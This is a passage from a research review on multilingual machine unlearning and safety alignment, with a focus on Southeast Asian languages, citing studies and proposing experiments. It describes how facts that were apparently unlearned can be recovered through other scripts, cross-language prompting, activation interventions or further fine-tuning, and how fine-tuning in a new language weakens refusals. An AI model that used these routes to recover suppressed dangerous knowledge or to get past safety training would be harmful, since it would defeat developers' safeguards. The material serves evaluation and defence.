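Finally, the measures are not equivalent. Even after a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.28, the model may still give the fact in other words. Bronec and Helcl (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, conclude that the variety of datasets and measures makes this research hard to compare, and they plan a common benchmark.

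### One language in two scripts

The best evidence that script has an effect of its own comes from changing the script while keeping the language the same. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) tested Llama 3 on TOFU in English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and in Hindi and Chinese written in Latin letters. The study unlearned 10% of TOFU's authors with a method that removes part of the model's weights. A model passed if a statistical test could not distinguish its behaviour on the forgotten facts from that of a model that had never learned them.

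After unlearning in English, Llama 3 passed in English, Spanish, Italian and romanized Hindi, but failed in Hindi in its usual script. The two Hindi versions had the same words and grammar, so neither syntax nor language family can explain the difference. Bilingual reviewers approved at least 93% of a sample in every version, which makes poor translation an unlikely cause. Lizzo and Heck used only one unlearning method for this comparison and tested no low-resource language.

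Unlearning in English seems to carry over better to other languages when they are written in Latin letters, because the text then looks more like the English examples. Safety training shows the opposite pattern. Ifebi and colleagues found that models refused far fewer harmful requests in romanized Korean and Chinese than in the usual scripts.

### Malay after Indonesian, and Khmer after English

None of these studies tested Malay or Khmer, so what follows is inference from other languages.

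Malay is probably one of the easiest languages for forgetting to reach from Indonesian. Standard Malay and standard Indonesian are varieties of the same language. They share an alphabet, have nearly the same grammar and spell most names the same way. Vij and colleagues found that models asked in Malay sometimes drifted into Indonesian, which suggests that the models barely separate the two. Forgetting should therefore spread from Indonesian to Malay at least as well as it did from Indonesian to English, where gradient difference cut the probability of a correct answer from 0.98 to 0.34. A gentle method such as NPO could still leave many facts intact.

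There are two likely exceptions. Some everyday words differ between Indonesian and Malay, so a fact that depends on one of them might remain. Malay is also written in Jawi, an Arabic-based script still used in Brunei and parts of Malaysia. If the results for Hindi apply, a fact unlearned in Indonesian could remain available in Jawi.

Unlearning in English would probably leave many facts in place in Khmer. Khmer belongs to a different language family, and because it has its own script, a Khmer question shares almost no tokens with the English examples. The closest comparison in Farashah and colleagues' experiment is Hindi, where unlearning in English with gradient difference lowered the figure only from 0.98 to 0.86.

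Khmer usually puts the verb between the subject and the object, as English does, while Hindi puts it at the end. If word order matters as much as Farashah and colleagues think, English unlearning might carry over to Khmer better than it did to Hindi. Script still seems a better predictor, because the correlation with syntax was weak, but no experiment has compared the two for a language like Khmer.

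The danger also depends on which language the model learned the fact in. If it learned someone's address only from English text, it may be unable to give the address in Khmer, though a Khmer speaker could ask for an English answer. The danger is greater if the address came from Khmer news reports. Facts that Qwen had learned in Chinese survived English unlearning completely, so a developer should unlearn such an address in Khmer as well.

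By the same reasoning, Javanese and Sundanese should behave more like Malay, since they are related to Indonesian and usually written in Latin letters. Burmese, Lao and Thai should behave more like Khmer. The low figures from Shao and colleagues, whose languages included Thai, show that strong enough unlearning can carry over to languages like these, though it probably also damages other knowledge.

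### An experiment for the region

Bronec and Helcl plan to test Czech and Slovak, whose speakers can understand each other, alongside Greek, which has a separate script. A similar design would suit Southeast Asia, where several pairs of languages could separate the possible causes:

| Comparison | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Malay in Latin letters and in Jawi | Script, with the language unchanged |
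| Khmer in its own script and in Latin letters | Script, in a language with little text |
| Indonesian and Javanese | The amount of text, with a shared alphabet and family |
| Thai and Lao | Close relationship, with different scripts |

Native speakers would translate TOFU into each language and spell the authors' names as people normally would. Researchers would teach a model the facts in one language at a time, make it unlearn two authors in English or Indonesian, and ask it about them in every language. They would stop each unlearning method once the model did no better in the language used for unlearning than a model that had never learned the facts. Otherwise, the forgetting from a stronger method would seem to spread further simply because the method had removed more.

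Evaluators would ask the model each question twice, once requesting an answer in the language of the question and once requesting an answer in English. They would also test it on related facts it should still know, to see whether it had forgotten only the targeted information or lost its ability in the language.

Two authors provide only 40 questions. If the model still answered 20% of them correctly, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points. Repeating the unlearning with ten different pairs of authors would give 400 questions and reduce the margin to about 4 points, without making any one model forget more.

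If a model forgot the facts when prompted in Khmer written in Latin letters but still recalled them in Khmer script, a developer could try adding examples in Khmer script to the unlearning data. If the model recalled them in both, script would not be the main obstacle, and the developer would have to look at how little Khmer the model had learned. The researchers should also repeat the test on real facts that a model learned in pretraining, because people will ask companies to remove facts of that kind.

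## Whether unlearned knowledge is removed or suppressed

Unlearning might remove a fact from a model's weights, or it might only suppress the fact, leaving it in the weights but stopping the model from stating it. Asking the model about the fact can't show which happened, because the model fails to answer in both cases.

Suppression is a bigger problem in a multilingual model. Suppose a developer trains a model to forget the Surabaya address in English and Indonesian. If the weights still contain the address, it may appear in Javanese, or when someone asks in Javanese for an answer in English. Asking in another language would not recover the address if it had been removed. Lu and Koehn, in *Learn and Unlearn* (2024), concluded that unlearning pushed false information into other languages instead of removing it completely.

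Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, give a clear example of suppression. They used questions in Hindi written in Latin letters to make a model unlearn which genre an invented author writes in. The probability of the correct answer fell from 0.54 to less than 0.001 when they asked in Latin letters, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 when they asked in the usual Hindi script. The expected answer was the same both times, so the fact was still in the model. The pattern held on average over 16 runs with two model families and two unlearning methods.

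Their full benchmark covers 174 combinations of language and script, including Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese, Minangkabau, Tagalog, Thai, Tok Pisin and Māori, but not Khmer, Lao or Burmese. A user could ask about a fact in any of the 174 and request the answer in any of them, which makes 30,276 possible pairings. Unlearning in every language isn't a good solution. When the team taught models facts in six languages and then unlearned them in all six, 14% of the answers still gave the facts in full, and 17% were gibberish, compared with 3% gibberish after unlearning in English alone.

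### Which layers unlearning changes

Xiang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B's activations for the same questions before and after it unlearned facts in English. The activations stayed similar through the early and middle layers and differed mainly in the later ones, which turn the model's internal representation into words. English questions and their translations also stayed about as close to each other in the early and middle layers as before. Unlearning seems to have left the internal representations that languages share largely intact.

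Another of their comparisons, a two-dimensional plot of activations, gave a less clear result. A model that had lost the facts should resemble the original model, which never learned them, but the unlearned model's points were separate from the original's, starting in the earliest layers. By layer 10, its points for Chinese questions had also moved away from those of the model that retained the facts. Unlearning therefore had some effect before the final layers, but it did not return the model to its original state.

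The team also tried to recover the facts, because similar activations don't prove that a fact has survived. By changing the unlearned model's internal activity, without further training, they restored about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen (on English questions) and 90% in Gemma 2 (9B). The team developed the intervention with English data, but it also restored some of the facts in the other four languages. Random changes of the same strength restored much less.

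These figures are close to a worst case, because the team chose the settings that recovered the most. An outsider would also need the model's weights, which are available to people who download an open model but not to ordinary users of a commercial chatbot. The result is strong evidence that much of the knowledge was still there, at least for facts that a model had learned through brief fine-tuning. It doesn't show whether unlearning removed the other half in Qwen or whether a better intervention could recover it.

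Earlier studies, mostly in English, found that brief further training could also bring back unlearned facts. This could affect Southeast Asia's regional models, since most of their developers start with a foreign open model and train it further on local text. If the original developer had suppressed dangerous knowledge rather than removed it, training on Thai or Khmer text might accidentally restore part of it. None of the multilingual studies described here tested this.

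### Subspace projection

Another study by Lizzo and Heck, *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, from January 2026, is more optimistic. Most unlearning methods train a model to stop giving certain answers. Subspace projection instead tries to find the part of the weights that holds the facts and take it out:

1. Train the model on the facts to forget and record how its weights change.
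2. Find the small number of directions that account for most of this change.
3. Do the same for unrelated tasks, and exclude any directions that overlap with them, to protect other knowledge.
4. Remove the remaining directions from the model's weights.

For a list of weights *w* and a single direction *u* of length 1, the last step is:

new *w* = *w* − (*w* · *u*) *u*

If *w* is (3, 4) and *u* is (1, 0), the new weights are (0, 4), because the method removes the part of *w* along *u* and leaves the rest unchanged. A real model has far more weights, and the method removes several directions at once.

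Lizzo and Heck tested the method on seven models from the Mistral, Llama and Aya families. As in their other study, the models had to forget 10% of the invented authors in TOFU, in five languages and in Hindi and Chinese written in Latin letters. The forgetting score is the p-value of TOFU's statistical test, which compares the unlearned model with one that never learned the facts. A score above 0.1 counts as a pass. The paper describes the comparison as one with the original model, which must be a slip, since a high score would then mean that nothing had changed.

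The table shows the results of unlearning in English. "Ability kept" is the model's score on the knowledge it should retain, as a share of its score before unlearning.

| Language of the test | Llama 3: forgetting score | Llama 3: ability kept | Aya 23: forgetting score | Aya 23: ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 97% | 0.315 | 92% |
| Spanish | 0.197 | 86% | 0.248 | 81% |
| Italian | 0.249 | 85% | 0.263 | 88% |
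| Hindi | 0.040 | 69% | 0.040 | 65% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.174 | 78% | 0.149 | 78% |
| Chinese | – | – | 0.046 | 54% |
| Chinese in Latin letters | – | – | 0.153 | 81% |

The method clearly did better than the six others in the study. After unlearning in English, none of those six passed in Spanish on Llama 3, and five left the model with less than a fifth of its Spanish ability. The paper describes "minimal degradation", but that fits only some of the languages. In Hindi and Chinese script, the models failed the forgetting test and lost the most ability. Those results are the most relevant to Khmer, Thai and Burmese, which also have their own scripts. Newer models did somewhat better. Llama 4 scored 0.085 in Hindi and kept 79% of its ability.

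### The shared part and the language-specific parts

Lizzo and Heck also compared the directions that the method found in each language. Many overlapped, so they separated the directions into a part that all the languages shared and a remainder specific to each.

Removing the shared part made the model pass the forgetting test in every language. The model kept most of its other abilities, so the abstract's phrase "harms all languages" refers to harm to the targeted facts. Removing the part specific to one language made the model forget the facts in that language, with a modest loss of ability and almost no effect on other languages.

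This result supports the idea of a shared space and suggests that a developer could target that space directly instead of unlearning in one language after another. When the team removed only the Hindi-specific part, the model passed the test in Hindi but still had the facts in the other languages, so a pass in Hindi doesn't rule out suppression. A pass in all seven versions is better evidence of removal, but the model could still have the facts in a form that none of the test questions reached.

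The study did not test whether the unlearned facts could be recovered. Xiang and colleagues did, but they used other unlearning methods, so the two results don't contradict each other. Subspace projection might remove facts that ordinary training only suppresses, or the facts might return under the kind of intervention Xiang and colleagues used.

### Dangerous knowledge

The usual test for unlearning dangerous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions published in 2024. According to *ICCU* (2026), it has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Models learn this knowledge in pretraining, so researchers don't have to teach it first, as they do with TOFU.

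According to *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), lower accuracy on the WMDP questions indicates stronger unlearning. With four options per question, a model that knew nothing would still get about 25% right by guessing. Researchers also check that the model still does well on MMLU, a general test with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects.

The WMDP paper also introduced an unlearning method called RMU, which changes the activations in a chosen layer. It minimizes a quantity of this form:

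loss = |h(dangerous text) − *v*|² + α |h(ordinary text) − h₀(ordinary text)|²

Here h is the model's activations, h₀ is the original model's activations, and *v* is a fixed random list of numbers. The first term scrambles the model's response to dangerous text, the second keeps its response to ordinary text the same, and the constant α sets the balance between them. The formula doesn't require the knowledge to disappear. In 2024, working in English, Jakub Łucki and colleagues recovered most of the dangerous knowledge that RMU had seemed to remove.

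There appears to be no published test of WMDP unlearning in any language other than English. One reason may be that many studies have used Zephyr-7B for WMDP, as *UnlearningSoup* (2026) still does. Zephyr is a version of Mistral 7B, which Lizzo and Heck class as an English-only model, so translating the questions would not reveal much unless researchers also used a more multilingual model.

Skow and colleagues tested RMU in many languages, but on invented facts. They stopped the unlearning once it had removed at least 95% of the access to the facts in the language used for unlearning, measured against a model that had never learned them. When both the question and the answer were in another language, it had removed an average of only 64%, and in the worst language only about a quarter. The worst language was often a major one, Russian for 27 of the 70 unlearned models and Chinese for four.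 It matters more than the average because people looking for dangerous knowledge can choose whichever language gives them the most access.

Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, came closer to a test of dangerous knowledge by using high school chemistry as a stand-in. They taught Llama 3.1 (8B) the answers in seven languages, then applied RMU in English, Spanish and Portuguese to one layer at a time. These are the average scores over all seven languages:

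| Layer changed, out of 32 | Chemistry (to forget) | History and law (to keep) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 59% |
| 2 | 1% | 22% |
| 9 | 1% | 55% |
| 16 | 0% | 57% |
| 30 | 74% | 59% |

Changing layer 2 destroyed much of the model's ability in the languages not used for unlearning, and changing layer 30 had almost no effect. Layers 9 and 16, where the languages' representations are most alike, gave the best results. In Qwen2.5, changing a similar layer cut the chemistry score from 47% to 13% in Indonesian and from 38% to 13% in Korean, although neither language was used for unlearning.

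Li and colleagues conclude that the method removed the knowledge instead of suppressing it. Their evidence is that, in a probe of the model's internal layers, the probability of the correct answer in English fell from 29% to 1.5% after they changed layer 9. But the original model had scored 23% before it learned the answers, and guessing among four options would give 25%. A model that had lost only its chemistry knowledge should return to about that level. A fall to 1.5% suggests that the model no longer put much probability on any of the four options, which scrambled activations could cause even if the knowledge survived. Li and colleagues did not try to recover the knowledge in their main experiments.

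Current conclusions about unlearning across languages therefore come mostly from tests that use invented authors and stereotypes, with a few on news and school subjects. These tests are useful for comparing methods, but they are weak evidence that a model has lost dangerous knowledge in Chinese or Indonesian, because that knowledge may have appeared many times in its pretraining data and in several languages.

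### Leaving the material out of pretraining

Retraining a model without the unwanted data is usually too expensive. Developers can avoid most of this expense for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, because they know in advance that they don't want the model to learn it and can filter the relevant documents out of the data before training. This doesn't work for most privacy requests, which arrive after the model has been trained.

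There is good evidence that filtering works in English. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing knowledge, far more than models with safeguards added after pretraining. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so filtering helps less when a model can search the web.

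The developer of a multilingual model would need a filter that works in every language in the training data. Existing safety classifiers work better in some languages than in others. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, did no better than chance on Burmese prompts in SEA-SafeguardBench. Missing some Burmese documents might not matter much, because few detailed technical texts on weapons are likely to exist in Burmese. Missing Chinese, Japanese or Korean ones would be more serious, and would also affect answers to questions in other languages. When Skow and colleagues taught models facts in one language, the average probability of the correct answer rose by 0.82 for questions in that language, and by 0.47 for questions in other languages when the answer was in the original language. Someone could therefore ask in Khmer for an answer in Chinese and then translate it.

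Filters also remove harmless text by mistake. English has plenty of other text on biology and medicine, but a language such as Lao might lose much of the little it has. Most regional developers start from someone else's model, so they can't filter the original pretraining data. They can, however, choose a base model whose developer filtered its data, and filter the local text they add.

For dangerous knowledge, filtering the training data seems a better starting point than unlearning, particularly for open models. Unlearning is still useful for private information and for anything the filter missed, but a developer that releases its model's weights shouldn't assume that unlearning has removed the knowledge.

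### An experiment that could tell them apart

Researchers could compare an unlearned model with one that never learned the facts, and make the same attempt at recovery on both. If unlearning had removed the facts, the two models should respond alike. Skow and colleagues already use a suitable measure, though they apply it only before any attempt at recovery:

access left = (unlearned model − model that never learned) / (model before unlearning − model that never learned)

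Suppose a model answers 90% of questions about certain facts correctly before unlearning and 14% afterwards, while a model that never learned them gets 10% by guessing. The access left is the unlearned model's lead over the model that never learned the facts, divided by the original model's lead. Here it is 4/80, or 5%, so unlearning appears to have worked. Both models then undergo the same recovery attempt, after which the unlearned model scores 60% and the other 15%. The access left is now 45/75, or 60%, so most of the knowledge had only been suppressed.

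The experiment should cover ordinary unlearning, subspace projection and changes to a single middle layer. Researchers could teach a model the facts in English and Indonesian, unlearn them in English, and attempt recovery in one language at a time. They would then test the model in Javanese, Thai and Khmer as well. One attempt should be ordinary further training on local text, because regional developers already do this. A successful recovery would prove that the facts had survived. A failed one would be weaker evidence that they had been removed, because someone might later find a better method. The team should therefore invite outsiders to try.

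For dangerous knowledge, specialists could translate part of WMDP into Chinese, Indonesian and Vietnamese and run the same comparison on a multilingual model, keeping any recovered versions private. The model that never learned the material would have to be pretrained on filtered data, so the experiment would also test the filter. If the filtered model answered the Chinese questions much better than the English ones, the filter had probably missed Chinese documents. If it stayed near the 25% expected from guessing in every language after the recovery attempts, while the unlearned model did not, developers of open models would have a strong reason to filter their pretraining data.

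## Whether alignment training can reach languages with little data

Filtering dangerous text out of pretraining data can keep a model from learning how to build a weapon, but not from writing a scam or an ethnic slur, since neither takes special knowledge. A model has to learn to refuse such requests, and few or no training examples for this exist in most of the region's languages.

Researchers have proposed several alignment training methods that need less data in the target language, the language in which the developer wants to make the model safer. The table compares what each method requires in that language.

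| Method | Needed in the target language | Languages tested in or near the region | Tested languages with little text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPO | 100 translated prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe answer | Chinese, Indonesian, Japanese, Javanese, Korean, Thai, Vietnamese | Javanese, Swahili |
| Self-distillation | Translated prompts without answers | Chinese, Japanese | Bengali |
| Shared safety pathways | Translated prompts and refusals, or nothing in one test | Chinese, Korean, Thai | Nepali, Swahili |
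| Templates | Thousands of machine-written examples, or nothing in one test | Chinese, Indonesian, Japanese, Javanese, Korean, Thai, Vietnamese | Hausa, Javanese |
| Fine-tuning and KTO | 25,000 examples based on forum posts | Singlish | Singlish |

None of these tests included Khmer, Burmese or Lao.

### Closing the reward gap

MPO, short for multilingual reward gap optimization, uses a model's own behaviour in English as the standard for its other languages. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, began with a measure they call the reward gap. For a prompt *x* with a safe answer *a* and an unsafe answer *b*:

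reward gap = log p(a|x) / |a| − log p(b|x) / |b|

Here |a| and |b| are the lengths of the answers in tokens. Dividing by length keeps long answers from scoring low just for being long. A large gap means the safe answer scores much higher than the unsafe one. On 100 pairs of answers from a public safety dataset, Llama 3.1 (8B) had an average gap of 1.58 in English, 0.29 in Korean and 0.04 in Bengali. It gave unsafe responses to 9%, 50% and 55% of the same prompts, respectively.

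MPO trains the model to make this quantity small:

loss = ( β × gap in target language − gap in English )² + | h(English) − h₀(English) |²

The English gap comes from a frozen copy of the model, so it stays fixed during training. The second term keeps the model's activations on English prompts, h, close to those of the frozen copy, h₀. With β at 1, raising the Bengali gap from 0.04 to 1 would cut the first term from 2.37 to 0.34.

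DPO keeps rewarding a wider gap, however wide it already is. MPO instead sets a separate target for each pair, based on the English original, which Zhao and colleagues think makes it less sensitive to bad translations. They trained Llama 3.1 on 100 pairs in English and machine translations of them into six other languages. These are some of the unsafe-response rates on MultiJail:

| Language | Before | After DPO | After MPO |
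|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6% | 6.4% | 2.2% |
| Chinese | 20.3% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Korean | 52.4% | 15.9% | 4.8% |
| Bengali | 49.5% | 22.9% | 12.4% |
| Swahili | 37.8% | 37.1% | 10.8% |

The method depends on having a strong language to copy. Using Bengali as the standard instead of English raised the average rate from 32% to 58%. For Qwen2.5, Chinese worked better than English. A developer in Jakarta could try Indonesian as the standard for Javanese, but only with a model that already refuses reliably in Indonesian.

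*How I Aligned Your Model* later tested a public MPO-trained version of Llama 3.1 on all of MultiJail, including Thai, Vietnamese and Javanese, and found no benefit from MPO. The model's average unsafe-response rate outside English was 3.9%, compared with 3.3% for the original model. The two studies probably disagree because they counted unsafe answers differently. Zhao and colleagues accepted only a meaningful refusal as safe, so an irrelevant answer counted as a failure. The later study counted an answer as unsafe only if it complied with the harmful request. MPO may therefore have replaced many confused answers with clear refusals, which is a smaller improvement than the table suggests.

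### Training without answers in the target language

MPO needs translated answers as well as prompts. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Bu and colleagues that needs no answers in the target language. It adds a term to the training loss, called multilingual consistency, which pushes a model's activations for the same prompt in different languages to point in the same direction. A simple loss of this kind would be:

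loss = safety loss in English + λ × [ 1 − cos( h(English prompt), h(translated prompt) ) ]

The cosine is 1 when two lists of activations point the same way, whatever their magnitudes, and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, activations of (3, 4) and (6, 8) would add nothing to the loss, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would add the full λ. The model learns to refuse from the English examples, and the added term pushes it toward treating the translated prompt the same way.

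Lemofouet and colleagues report that the method generalized better across languages and tasks, but they give no figures. Aziz and colleagues found that models often fail to refuse in Burmese and Khmer even when their activations distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. If this failure comes from the later layers, where a model composes its answer, making prompts in different languages look alike in the middle layers may not fix it.

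*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) also doesn't need answers, because the model learns from its own output. Its prompts come from XSafety, which has 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages. XSafety's creators translated them by machine, and professionals then proofread the translations twice. Doing the same for Khmer would be a large job, and it would be much larger for a language that translation software doesn't cover.

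*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) does without gradual training altogether. It finds the small share of weights that matter most for safety, then calculates a single adjustment that moves the model's activations on harmful prompts in weaker languages towards those that lead to refusal. The study tested Llama 3.2 (1B), a very small model, on 313 harmful prompts per language. A guard model counted the unsafe responses:

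| Language | Before | After weight editing | After MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 31 | 4 | 9 |
| Thai | 69 | 30 | 23 |
| Indonesian | 104 | 38 | 70 |
| Bengali | 179 | 144 | 152 |
| Hebrew | 109 | 115 | 135 |

MPO clearly helped in the three Southeast Asian languages tested, perhaps because this model had much more room to improve than the larger Llama 3.1. Both methods did little in Bengali and made the model less safe in Hebrew, so a developer can't assume that a gain in Thai will extend to an untested language.

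### Shared safety pathways

Some researchers try to find the parts of a model that produce refusals and train only those. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, looked for chains of neurons that carry a refusal from layer to layer, which they call safety pathways. They searched for them separately in English and nine other languages, including Thai, Korean, Chinese and Nepali:

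1. Score each neuron by how much it contributes to refusing 802 harmful prompts and to answering 1,000 ordinary ones. Keep those that rank near the top only for refusals.
2. Link two of these neurons in neighbouring layers if they tend to be active together on harmful prompts but not on ordinary ones. Also link them if changing the first affects the second far more than changing a random neuron does.
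3. Compare the links in each language with those in English. The links that appear in both are the shared pathways.

Replacing the shared pathways' activity with its average on harmless prompts raised Qwen3's unsafe-response rate on MultiJail from 44% to 79%. Doing the same to an equal number of random links left the rate at 44%. Like the shared refusal direction, this result suggests that models use some of the same mechanisms to refuse in different languages.

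Miao and colleagues then translated harmful prompts and safe answers from English and trained only the weights on the safety pathways, which make up under 1% of the model's weights. In Llama 3.1, the average unsafe-response rate over English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili fell from 34.9% to 4.6%, compared with 6.2% for MPO. But their MPO figures match those of Zhao and colleagues to the second decimal place, so they seem to have copied those figures rather than trained both methods on the same data. The gap between the two methods may therefore come partly from different training examples.

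Choosing which weights to train mattered more in Qwen3 than in Llama. Training the chosen weights cut Llama's average rate from 32% to 5%, and training a random set of the same size cut it to 9%, so most of the benefit came from the training examples. In Qwen3, the chosen weights cut the rate from 28% to 8%, but random weights cut it only to 27%.

The most useful result for languages with no safety data comes from a test that left one language out of training at a time. Gemma 2's unsafe-response rate on MultiJail fell from 13.7% to 2.9% in Nepali and from 10.2% to 1.9% in Korean when those languages were left out, but only from 13.0% to 7.3% when Bengali was. The study included Thai, but its main comparison with other methods has no Thai score. Llama's scores in maths and general knowledge hardly changed after training, but such tests don't measure over-refusal.

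### Templates in 44 languages

A developer could also generate far more training data automatically. Models often refuse to translate harmful prompts, so *How I Aligned Your Model* first replaced the harmful words with neutral labels. A model then translated the resulting templates and replaced the labels with words in the new language, harmful in some examples and harmless in others. This turned 2,000 English prompts into about 1.5 million in 44 languages. The team fine-tuned several open models on about 400,000 examples from this process, mixed with general instruction data, and then applied DPO.

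The models also became safer in 16 languages that were not in the training data:

| Model | 43 trained languages besides English | 16 untrained languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |
| Apertus (8B) | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Olmo 3 (7B) | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |

Most of the 16 languages are European, and several, such as Catalan and Bosnian, have close relatives in the training data. Apertus improved less in Hausa, which has much less text, with its rate falling from 11.1% to 6.9%. On MultiJail, Llama's average rate in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese fell from 4.3% to 1.7%, although Javanese was not a training language. In Indonesian, which was a training language, Llama's rate on the team's own test fell from 14.6% to 1.7%.

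*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that refusals transfer better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. This fits the earlier result that Sailor2 became much safer in Javanese after training in Indonesian. Khmer has no similarly close relative. Its largest relative is Vietnamese, which has a different script and very different grammar and vocabulary.

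Llama did substantially worse on tests of general ability after the training. Its score on GSM8K, a test of school maths, fell from 84% to 69%, and its score on MMLU fell from 72% to 64%. The team suspects that the quality of the general instruction data partly caused the drop in maths. The effect on over-refusal was less clear. On harmless versions of the team's own prompts, Llama's refusal rate in languages other than English rose from 4.5% to 14.1% after fine-tuning, then fell to 5.3% after DPO. On a separate English test, its refusal rate rose from 5% to 25% by the end of training, but the team's judge classified about a fifth of that test's supposedly harmless prompts as harmful.

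Machine-written data also needs a model that writes the language well. Human reviewers in 11 languages agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels they checked, but with only 65% of the "harmless" ones. A language such as Enga may have no model that can write the examples and few people available to check them.

### Singlish

In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025), most of them from the Singapore government's technology agency, trained SEA-LION v2.1 to stop producing toxic text in Singlish. They built conversational prompts around real posts from a popular Singaporean forum and from Reddit. GPT-4o wrote refusals for the unsafe prompts using a list of harmful Singlish terms. They trained each version of the model on 25,000 examples.

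The team began with supervised fine-tuning and then used Kahneman-Tversky optimization, or KTO. DPO needs two answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. KTO needs only one answer, with a label saying whether it is good or bad:

loss for a good answer = 1 − σ( β (r − z) )

loss for a bad answer = 1 − σ( β (z − r) )

Here r is log(p/q), which measures how much more likely the answer is under the model than under a frozen copy of it. The reference point z measures how far the model has moved from that copy overall. At the start of training, r and z are both zero and the loss is 0.5. If β is 1 and z stays at zero, doubling the probability of a good answer lowers its loss to 0.33. The method suits languages with little data because a speaker can label one answer at a time and nobody has to write an alternative.

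| Version of SEA-LION | Toxic responses to unsafe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning and KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuning and KTO, unsafe prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |
| Fine-tuning and DPO, unsafe prompts only | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |

The paper's abstract says toxicity fell by 99%, and Lemofouet and colleagues repeat the figure. But a fall from 50.5% to 8.7% is a reduction of 83%, and 99% is closer to the final refusal rate. The final refusal and toxicity rates add up to more than 100%, so at least 8% of the responses must have counted as both refusals and toxic, perhaps because they repeated an offensive term while declining to use it. The true reduction in toxicity may therefore be larger than 83%.

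Supervised fine-tuning produced nearly all of the improvement, and KTO added little. The results also don't show that KTO is better than DPO. With only unsafe prompts, both methods made the model refuse many harmless requests, and KTO avoided this only when the team included safe prompts. DPO can also use safe prompts if each is paired with a preferred helpful answer and a rejected needless refusal. The template study trained its models this way, and over-refusal on its own prompts fell. For a developer, including enough harmless requests therefore seems more important than choosing between KTO and DPO.

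Fine-tuning followed by KTO lowered the model's average score on a set of general tests by 2.9%, a small loss compared with the gain in safety. It is less clear how well the method would work for the region's other languages. Singlish shares much of its vocabulary with English, and Singapore has busy online forums, a toxicity classifier made for Singlish and a public agency willing to fund the work. Few of the other languages have any of these advantages.

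### When learning a new language weakens refusals

Training a model in a new language can also make it less safe. In *Tongue-Tied*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 on harmless text in Newari, a language of Nepal. The fine-tuned model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 100 harmful requests in Newari and 32 of 100 in English. By comparison, the three open models that Wang and colleagues tested complied with under 10% of harmful requests in English, though with different prompts.

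The new language may not be the main cause, since Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had earlier found that fine-tuning on harmless English data can weaken refusals too. Developers face the same risk whatever the cause. To separate the effect of the language from that of fine-tuning itself, an experiment would have to train the same model on the same text in English and in Newari.

The Newari result is relevant to most of Southeast Asia's regional models. SahabatAI was less safe in Indonesian than the Google model with the same base. In the Singlish experiment, SEA-LION refused 9% of unsafe prompts before its safety training, while Llama 3, the model it was built on, refused 16%. The second difference is small, but both are in the direction expected from the Newari result.

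A developer that adds Khmer to an open model should therefore test the model's refusals in Khmer, and test them again in English and every other language the model supports. The developer should also mix examples of refusals and harmless answers into the Khmer data, though Aya needed only a small share of refusals.

### Whether safety has to enter in pretraining

Lucas and colleagues argue that alignment training comes too late for low-resource languages, partly because reward models fail in those languages. They credit pretraining with a 78–89% reduction in harm, but that reduction came from fine-tuning Aya, and people rated Aya's answers only in English, Arabic and Hindi.

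Newer results suggest that later training can be effective. In the template study, Llama's unsafe-response rate in Swahili fell from 16.8% to 2.6%. None of the methods in this section relies on a separate reward model, so the failure of reward models in Hausa or Igbo doesn't affect them directly.

But later training can fail in a language that a model barely knows. After the template training, Olmo 3's rate of unsafe responses in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though Amharic was one of the training languages. Olmo's Amharic may have been too poor at first for it to give harmful answers, and the training may have improved its Amharic more than its refusals. Apertus and Llama both became much safer in Amharic with the same examples, so the outcome depends on the model as well as the data. Pretraining is one of the main differences between models.

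The direct evidence for adding safety to pretraining comes from English. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Pratyush Maini and colleagues filtered harmful web text, rewrote some of it in a safer form and added examples of refusals. The share of unsafe responses from their small model fell from 39% to 8%. The method needs a lot of text and a reliable classifier to sort it. Khmer and Javanese have much less text than English and far fewer reliable classifiers.

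Regional developers could instead add refusals to the local text they use for further pretraining, which would cost far less than training a model from scratch. No published test appears to have examined whether this works better than adding the same refusals afterwards.

### How many examples are enough

To answer that question, researchers could take one open model and prepare three versions of it for Khmer. Each would see the same 1,000 Khmer safety examples, half of them harmful prompts with refusals and half harmless prompts with useful answers:

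| Version | Further pretraining on Khmer text | When it sees the safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | In fine-tuning |
| B | Yes | In fine-tuning |
| C | Yes | Mixed into the further pretraining |

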